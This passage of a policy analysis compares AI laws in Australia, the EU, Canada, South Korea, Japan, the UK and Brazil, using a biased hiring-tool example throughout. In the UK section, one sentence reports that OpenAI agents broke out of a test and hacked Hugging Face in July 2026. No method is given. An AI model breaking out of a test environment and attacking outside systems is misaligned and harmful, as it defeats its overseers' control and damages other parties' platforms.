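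An Australian hospital network that uses the tool to fill jobs in Australia is generally not covered, even if some applicants live in Ireland, because its recruiters use the rankings in Australia. The network could be covered if it sent the rankings to an agency in Dublin that used them to decide whom to interview. The Act's preamble refers to output *intended* for use in the EU, so a vendor that didn't know about the agency might be able to argue that its own duties didn't apply.

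The Australian nurse ordinarily has no rights under the Act. She might still benefit if the vendor sells the same product in both countries and tests it once for everyone. But the vendor could instead train a separate version on Australian hiring records and leave it untested.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The high-risk duties for listed uses were supposed to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. This is now the timetable:

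| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including notices about chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without consent; marking of AI-generated content by systems on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, 16 months late |
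| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for regulated products, a year late |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* described a version in which the high-risk duties would start 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards or guidance were available, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. The adopted law has fixed dates instead, which are easier for companies to plan for, but the duties will start even if the standards are late again.

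A transitional rule could matter as much as the delay. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, except those intended for public authorities. One sale before that date is enough to exempt later copies of the same design. A vendor that sold its first copy in November 2027 could keep selling the same design to private hospitals for years without meeting the high-risk duties. Software changes often, so many vendors will eventually lose the exemption, but it gives vendors of biased tools a reason not to redesign them.

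The Omnibus also softened some of the duties:

- Companies now have to support their staff's understanding of AI, where before they had to ensure that it was sufficient.
- AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone.
- More companies can use simplified documentation, and somewhat larger firms now get the lower limits on fines.
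- Machinery will come mainly under its own safety law, which the Commission must update to include similar AI requirements.
- Providers that claim the exemption for low-risk systems have to register less information.

Other changes, including the new bans, made the Act stricter. The duty to make supply agreements now explicitly covers AI models, and companies can be fined for breaching it. Deployers can also process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias. An Irish hospital could use such data to check whether the tool disadvantages disabled applicants, though it would need strict safeguards.

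The Omnibus pauses the EU's rules for hiring software for at least 16 months, but it does not pause the law as a whole. National Law Review warned companies not to treat it as a broad pause, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS noted in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the EU had kept its risk-based approach.

### What the delay shows

The EU said it postponed its high-risk rules mainly because the technical standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment were all late. These delays had created "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected", and keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs. The regulation doesn't estimate the size of that increase.

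The standards matter because the Act describes many duties in general terms. A provider has to examine its data for bias, but the Act doesn't specify which statistical tests are good enough. Regulators presume that a provider complies if it follows an official European standard. Without such a standard, a careful provider might pay for far more testing than it needs, while a careless one could do very little and claim it was enough.

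Australia would probably have had the same problem. The mandatory guardrails were just as general, and the department was considering letting companies show compliance through standards. It also acknowledged that its choice of who would do the conformity assessments might depend on the number of qualified assessors. If Parliament had passed an AI Act in 2025 that took effect a year later, it might well have had to postpone the duties too.

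The Omnibus also supports the Productivity Commission's concern about duplication. The European Commission now has until 2 August 2027 to identify where product safety laws already provide equal protection, so that it can limit the overlapping duties. The Australian department had a better plan, which was to map such overlaps before legislating.

But the delay does not show that the high-risk duties fail to protect people, or that their burdens outweigh their benefits, because no vendor has yet had to comply with them. Nobody has measured how many biased hiring tools the duties catch or how many useful products they keep off the market. Useful evidence is unlikely before 2028, and the exemption for older systems may delay it further.

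### Whether Australia should align with the Act

The department wanted the guardrails to work alongside foreign rules so that Australian exporters wouldn't face unnecessary costs. It also thought alignment would attract investment and help prevent countries from competing to have the weakest rules. The first argument is the most convincing, because a vendor that already needs a bias test and technical documentation for its Irish customers could reuse much of that work in Australia. Even vendors that never export could benefit from the information that overseas model companies will already have prepared for their European customers.

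Alignment with the European Union's rules helps a vendor that sells only in Australia much less than one that also sells in the EU. If Australia has no binding rules, the local vendor pays nothing for compliance, so copying the European rules would add a new cost. The harm those rules would prevent in Australia has to justify that cost.

The Act would also be hard to copy. Its product route depends on a long list of European safety laws, and its idea of risk depends on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has no federal equivalent in Australia. An Australian version would need so much rewriting that companies might have to follow two sets of rules that looked alike but differed in detail. European regulators also wouldn't automatically accept an Australian certificate, although this matters less for hiring tools, since vendors can assess those themselves.

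Another reason not to copy the whole Act now is that the EU is still writing its standards. Australia could adopt a provision in 2027 that the EU then amends.

Australia could get most of the benefit by writing a narrower duty and accepting EU paperwork as proof of compliance. For example, Parliament could require vendors to test hiring tools for bias, and let them submit test results prepared for the EU if those results covered applicants similar to Australia's. Vendors already selling in the EU would have little extra work, and those selling only in Australia would have to meet a single duty instead of the whole Act. Australia wouldn't have to wait until December 2027, because the test doesn't depend on a European standard. It would have to set its own pass mark, though, since neither the guardrails nor the Act sets one.

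## Comparison with Canada, South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom and Brazil

In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that most leading AI models come from firms headquartered in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British law. Australia, Canada, South Korea, Japan and Brazil have the same problem. All six countries are middle powers, with sizeable economies but little power to set terms alone. A developer that dislikes the European Union's rules has to consider losing a market of some 450 million people, compared with about 28 million in Australia.

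These countries also depend on foreign suppliers for AI. In July 2026 British MPs cited American restrictions on some of Anthropic's models as an example of the risk of relying on allies, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*. A middle power therefore has to consider whether a foreign developer will obey a new rule and whether it might respond by leaving the market.

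This matters much less for the hospital network's hiring tool, because the vendor and the network are both in Australia.

### Canada's lapsed bill

Canada came close to passing the kind of law Australia considered. Its government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. The main duties would have applied to "high-impact" systems, but the first version left the government to define these later, so Parliament had to debate the bill without knowing which systems those duties would cover. In late 2023 the minister proposed a list of categories that included hiring.

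A vendor of hiring software would have had to assess and reduce the risk of harm, including bias, and keep records. The maximum fine for breaking these rules would have been C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was higher, rising to C$25 million or 5% for the worst offences. A commissioner inside the industry ministry would have enforced the law. Critics thought this put the commissioner too close to a minister whose job included promoting the industry.

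The bill lapsed on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and had Parliament prorogued, which ends unfinished government bills. The next government chose not to revive it. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said he would put less emphasis on regulation and more on economic benefits, and the government had not introduced a replacement by the end of the year.

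Canada does have some narrower binding rules. Federal agencies must assess the impact of automated decision systems before using them. In Quebec, organisations must tell people when a decision about them is fully automated. Since January 2026, Ontario employers with at least 25 staff have had to state in public job advertisements whether they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants.

The Ontario rule would help the nurse more than Australia's new privacy disclosure duty, which an employer can meet with a line in a privacy policy. She would learn about the ranking tool before she applied. But Ontario doesn't require anyone to test the tool, so she still wouldn't know that it marked her down for caring for a relative.

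### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea did pass a general law. Its AI Basic Act, which has applied since 22 January 2026, puts three main sets of duties on companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it:

- For "high-impact" AI, they must manage risks, provide human oversight, keep documents and explain results as far as is technically feasible.
- They must tell users in advance that a product uses high-impact or generative AI, and label what generative AI produces.
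- If a model took at least 10^26 operations to train, its developer must assess and reduce its risks and have a system for handling safety incidents.

The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the Act. It can fine a company at most 30 million won (about A$30,000), and it promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so the earliest possible fine is in late January 2027. Even then, the maximum fine would be less than the A$50,000 cost of the bias test in the earlier example. A vendor would normally be fined over its risk management only if it ignored an order to correct the problem, so it could skip the test and wait to see whether the ministry noticed.

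#### Deciding what is high-impact

Kim (2026) explained in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* that to meet the Korean test, a system must belong to a field listed in the Act, such as hiring or lending, and pose a serious enough risk. The list doesn't settle common cases quickly, because a company whose product is on it still has to judge the risk. This is a drawback of using a similar combination in Australia, where it had looked like a good compromise.

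South Korean companies have found it difficult to tell how the AI Basic Act applies to them. Cho (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, reports that the ministry's support desk had received 461 online queries by September 2026, including 117 about whether a system was high-impact and 212 about transparency duties such as labelling. The count doesn't show how common the confusion is, because companies that understood the law had no reason to write. But the questions continued after the ministry had published detailed guidelines. Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told Cho that binding law should define "significant impact" so that companies can predict whether they are covered.

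The labelling guidelines let a company mark AI-generated content invisibly, for instance in a file's metadata, but the company must also tell people at least once in text or speech. Companies complained that this requirement made the invisible option nearly useless. Parliament is considering an amendment that would divide the labelling duties between the developers of models and the companies that use them.

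#### A gap that might leave out the employer

At a seminar in November, Kang Ji-won, of the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, described a more serious problem. The Act covers companies that "provide" AI. A bank that builds its own loan-screening software provides loans and uses the AI only internally, so it could argue that it has no duties as an AI business. It might then not have to tell applicants that software had assessed them. Kim reported that Kang didn't claim this reading was correct, but wanted the government to rule it out.

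The hospital network could make the same argument, since it provides health care and uses the ranking tool internally. The vendor would still be covered because it sells the tool, but the nurse deals only with the network. The Australian proposal avoided this gap by defining deployers to include organisations that use AI internally.

Kang also thought it unclear how to treat a system that scores applicants when a person makes the final decision. Someone has to establish how much the score influenced the result, and the word "determination" in the Australian proposal left the same dispute open.

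Jung Jun-hwa, of the National Assembly Research Service, said the Act does too little to divide liability between developers and operators or to compensate people who are harmed. Jung was particularly concerned about AI agents, which can take many steps before anyone checks them, and wanted companies to keep records that would let an investigator reconstruct an accident. But Jung wanted the government to estimate the social and economic effects of any new rule before legislating, much as the Productivity Commission did in Australia.

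### Japan's law without penalties

Japan passed a law in May 2025 to promote AI research and use, and it took full effect that September. A headquarters of cabinet ministers, led by the prime minister, prepares a national plan. The government can investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and offer guidance to the companies involved.

Businesses must cooperate with the government's measures, but the law sets no penalty for refusing. It has no high-risk category either, so nothing about the hiring tool would trigger a duty to test it. The detailed advice is in voluntary guidelines for businesses, and Japan was still relying on voluntary guidance in July 2026, according to Matulionyte (2026), in *Australia wants to ‘manage’ AI. What will that look like?*

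Japan's approach is close to the one Australia chose in December 2025. Both countries use existing law to deal with harms and advice for everything else, and both have a safety institute that cannot issue fines. The main difference is that Japan put its coordinating body and its power to investigate into legislation. This gives officials a clear reason to question vendors, although vendors can ignore their advice unless another law, such as one on privacy or discrimination, backs it.

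### The United Kingdom's existing regulators

The United Kingdom has no general AI law. Existing regulators apply data protection, equality and other laws to AI in their own fields, with the penalties those laws provide. The largest fine for a data protection breach, for example, is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

In its 2024 manifesto, the UK's governing Labour Party promised "binding regulation" for the few companies making the most powerful models. The government had not introduced the legislation by October 2026, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The government did gain powers under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make rules on AI safety, mainly about illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them by then.

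Britain instead relies on its AI Security Institute, which tests models before and after release with developers' voluntary cooperation. After OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the chair of the Commons science committee asked the minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In October, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government wanted to lead on AI regulation but could not agree on how far the rules should go.

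#### The human rights report

Two parliamentary committees answered that question differently from ministers. The first, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, drew its members from both Houses, took more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, it asked for an AI Bill and a new regulator. It found the current law "patchy and confused" and objected that large developers could pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations are often worse placed to prevent harm.

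The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) describes the committee's scheme in more detail. Higher-risk systems would have stricter duties, and some would need approval before use. Parliament would ban uses that are incompatible with human rights, after a public consultation on which uses to ban. Everyone in the supply chain would have to take reasonable care to prevent unacceptable harm, with the level of care depending on their role and the size of the risk.

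This is stricter than the Australian guardrails in one respect, because the Australian government had been willing to consider letting developers certify themselves. The British committee also wrote that having a "human in the loop" does not by itself amount to meaningful human involvement. That would help the nurse, because the strongest British safeguards on automated decisions apply only where no person was meaningfully involved. The hospital network could argue that its recruiters were involved, although none of them ever opened her application.

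#### The report on frontier AI

The second report, *Guardrails for growth*, came out on 18 November and focused on frontier models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in British arrangements. Australia's November obligations would at least partly fill four of them, judging by the government's brief descriptions.

| Gap in the British framework | Australia's planned rules for frontier developers |
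|---|---|
| No definition of harms and acceptable risk | Not announced |
| No legal power to gain access to models | Duty to allow independent evaluation |
| No independent check of safety claims | Duty to allow independent evaluation |
| Weak controls on training and internal use | Security controls at every stage |
| No safety evidence required before release | Not announced |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Duty to notify the government rapidly |
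| No power to stop a model's deployment | Not announced |
| Weak safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed | Not announced |
| Inadequate liability and compensation | Criminal liability under consideration |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | Protected reporting under consideration |

The eighth gap is especially hard for a middle power to close. Once a developer publishes an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run, no regulator can recall it. The committee noted that Chinese developers are releasing more of these models and that businesses may adopt them widely because they cost little.

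The committee thought no single law would be enough. It wanted targeted rules for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for individuals, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. It has begun taking evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency to secure that convention in 2027.

#### Why the government refused

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a frontier AI law. He said that independent testing before release should not be a legal requirement, and that no single country could pass such a law. According to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026), his main fear was that Britain would lose access to the most advanced models. Officials also worried that a new regulator might cause the AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American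 models.

The second worry is quite plausible. A company may be willing to show an unfinished model to researchers who can only advise it, but less willing to do so if their findings could lead to a fine. A legal right of access would solve this only if Britain could enforce it against a company based in California.

The argument about losing models altogether is harder to assess. The restrictions that worried MPs in July came from the American government at a time when Britain had no frontier AI law, so not legislating doesn't guarantee access. A developer's decision to give up the British market would also depend on how much the law cost it. Reporting an incident costs a large company very little, but letting a regulator delay a release by several months could cost it a great deal. Reynolds's argument is therefore much stronger against a power to delay releases than against incident reporting.

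Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee that wrote *Guardrails for growth*, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Australia may soon provide some evidence on who is right, because Albanese promised mandatory independent evaluation less than four weeks before Reynolds ruled it out.

### Brazil's unfinished bill

Brazil's Senate passed a broad AI bill in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies also has to approve it. The bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November 2026, according to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026).

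The Senate's version, which the Chamber can still change, resembles the European Union's AI Act. It would ban some uses and put stricter duties on a list of high-risk ones, including recruitment. People affected by a high-risk system could ask for an explanation, contest the decision and request a human review. The data protection authority would coordinate enforcement with the regulators of each sector. The maximum fine would be R$50 million (very roughly A$13 million) for each breach, or 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil.

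Brazil's bill would also make AI developers pay copyright holders for using their work. Australia has promised creators control over how their work is used and what is charged for it. Matulionyte noted that developers in the United States, the European Union and Japan generally don't have to pay in the same way. If Brazil and Australia both carry out their plans, Australia would have at least one large ally in arguing with foreign developers about payment.

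For now, Brazilians depend mainly on existing law, such as the data protection law, which lets people ask for a review of decisions made entirely by automated means. A narrower bill on the rights of AI consumers passed a Chamber committee in June 2026, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). It includes audits for algorithmic discrimination and a right to human review. The audits would be useful for something like the hiring tool, but the bill might not cover the nurse, because a job applicant isn't obviously a consumer.

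### Whether other countries were retreating

Matulionyte thought Australia's decision to drop the mandatory guardrails appeared to fit an international trend towards lighter regulation. A good deal of evidence supports this view. Canada abandoned its bill, Britain has not introduced the law that Labour promised, and the European Union has postponed its high-risk duties.

The trend away from binding AI rules is weaker than it looks. When Australia set the guardrails aside in December 2025, South Korea's binding law was seven weeks from taking effect. Brazil's bill has moved slowly, but nobody has withdrawn it. Japan never had binding AI rules to abandon. In August 2026 the European Union began enforcing its transparency duties and its rules for general-purpose models (Lee and Nam, 2026, *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"*).

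Governments have mostly become more cautious about imposing broad duties on ordinary high-risk uses. Even South Korea, which adopted such duties, set very low fines and then delayed them. In early November, its national AI strategy committee decided that further AI legislation should begin with changes to existing laws, ZDNet Korea reported. Australia's Productivity Commission also recommended starting with existing laws, but South Korea already has a general AI law.

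In late 2025, an Australian minister could truthfully say that several similar countries had no AI Act, but it would have been misleading to add that they had all tried binding rules and found them harmful. Canada's AI bill never took effect, and the British government never published one.

### Whether Australia is a first mover

In his July speech, Albanese said Australia would be the first country to bring AI issues into "a single, national framework". Matulionyte called this overstated, pointing to the European Union's AI Act and its AI Office.

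Other countries make similar claims. *South Korea Passes World’s First AI Laws* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes South Korea's law as the first, while Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) calls the same law the world's second. The European Union adopted its law first, but South Korea's duties on high-impact AI took effect before the European equivalents, so Australia isn't first by either date of adoption or date of effect.

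The claim is easier to defend if it refers to the combination of subjects. None of the other five countries has put data centres' power and water use, copyright and the safety of frontier models into one law. Australia might also be the first of the six to make independent evaluation of frontier models a legal duty. South Korea's safety duties for very large models rely mainly on the developer's own assessment. But Australia has only announced these rules, and Canada's experience shows that proposed rules may not become law.

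Australia is behind South Korea in regulating ordinary high-risk AI. Even if it had passed the guardrails in 2025, it would not have been the first country to act, which weakens the argument that it would have had to take the risk alone.

### What binding laws have changed so far

South Korea is the only one of the six countries with broad, binding duties on high-risk AI, so it offers the best chance to see their effects. But its Act has been in force for less than a year, without fines, and there is no good measurement yet of its effect on investment, adoption or harm.

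There are a few signs that companies are changing their behaviour. Kim reported Kang as saying that companies were considering a separate "medium-risk" category for services that could hurt consumers but probably aren't high-impact. If they adopt it, the law will have led them to check products it doesn't clearly cover. The queries to the support desk also show that companies are spending time on compliance. Neither sign shows whether biased software has harmed fewer applicants.

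Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, said that differences between national rules discourage companies from investing in AI. It also praised South Korea for putting guidance before punishment in the first year, according to Shim (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*. AWS has a financial interest in this view because it sells the same services in many countries and would save money if their rules matched.

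The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee used OECD estimates to suggest that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. Like the Productivity Commission's A$116 billion, this figure doesn't measure the effect of safety rules.

Comparing South Korea with Japan after the Korean fines begin could provide better evidence. Both are rich Asian economies, but only South Korea has penalties for high-impact AI. Researchers could test hiring tools sold in each country with applications that are identical except for a career break, then repeat the test a year later. The two job markets differ in other ways, and a maximum fine of A$30,000 may be too small to change much. Researchers who found no effect could therefore conclude little about a law with larger penalties.

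### The six countries compared

The table covers general AI laws and the main existing rules that a hiring tool or a frontier model might come under.

| Country | What binds now | What triggers a duty | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Existing law, with a privacy disclosure duty from 10 December 2026 | Varies by law; planned rules would cover frontier developers and large data centres | Existing regulators; AI safety regulator planned | Varies by law; not yet set for frontier developers | Legislation expected in early 2027 |
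| Canada | Existing law and some federal and provincial AI rules | Varies; in Ontario, using AI to screen job applicants | Existing federal and provincial bodies | Varies by law | Bill lapsed in January 2025; no replacement by the end of that year |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | A listed use with a serious risk, generative AI, or training above 10^26 operations | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won | In force; no fines before late January 2027 |
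| Japan | Existing law and a 2025 promotion law | No risk trigger in the promotion law | Existing regulators; a cabinet headquarters coordinates policy | None under the promotion law | Still relying on voluntary guidance in July 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Existing law | Varies by law | Existing regulators; the AI Security Institute only tests and advises | Varies; £17.5 million or 4% of turnover for data protection | Business secretary rejected a frontier AI law on 6 December 2026 |
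| Brazil | Existing law | Varies; the bill would add listed high-risk uses | Existing regulators; the bill would have the data protection authority coordinate them | Varies; R$50 million or 2% of Brazilian revenue under the bill | Bill still in the Chamber on 5 November 2026 |
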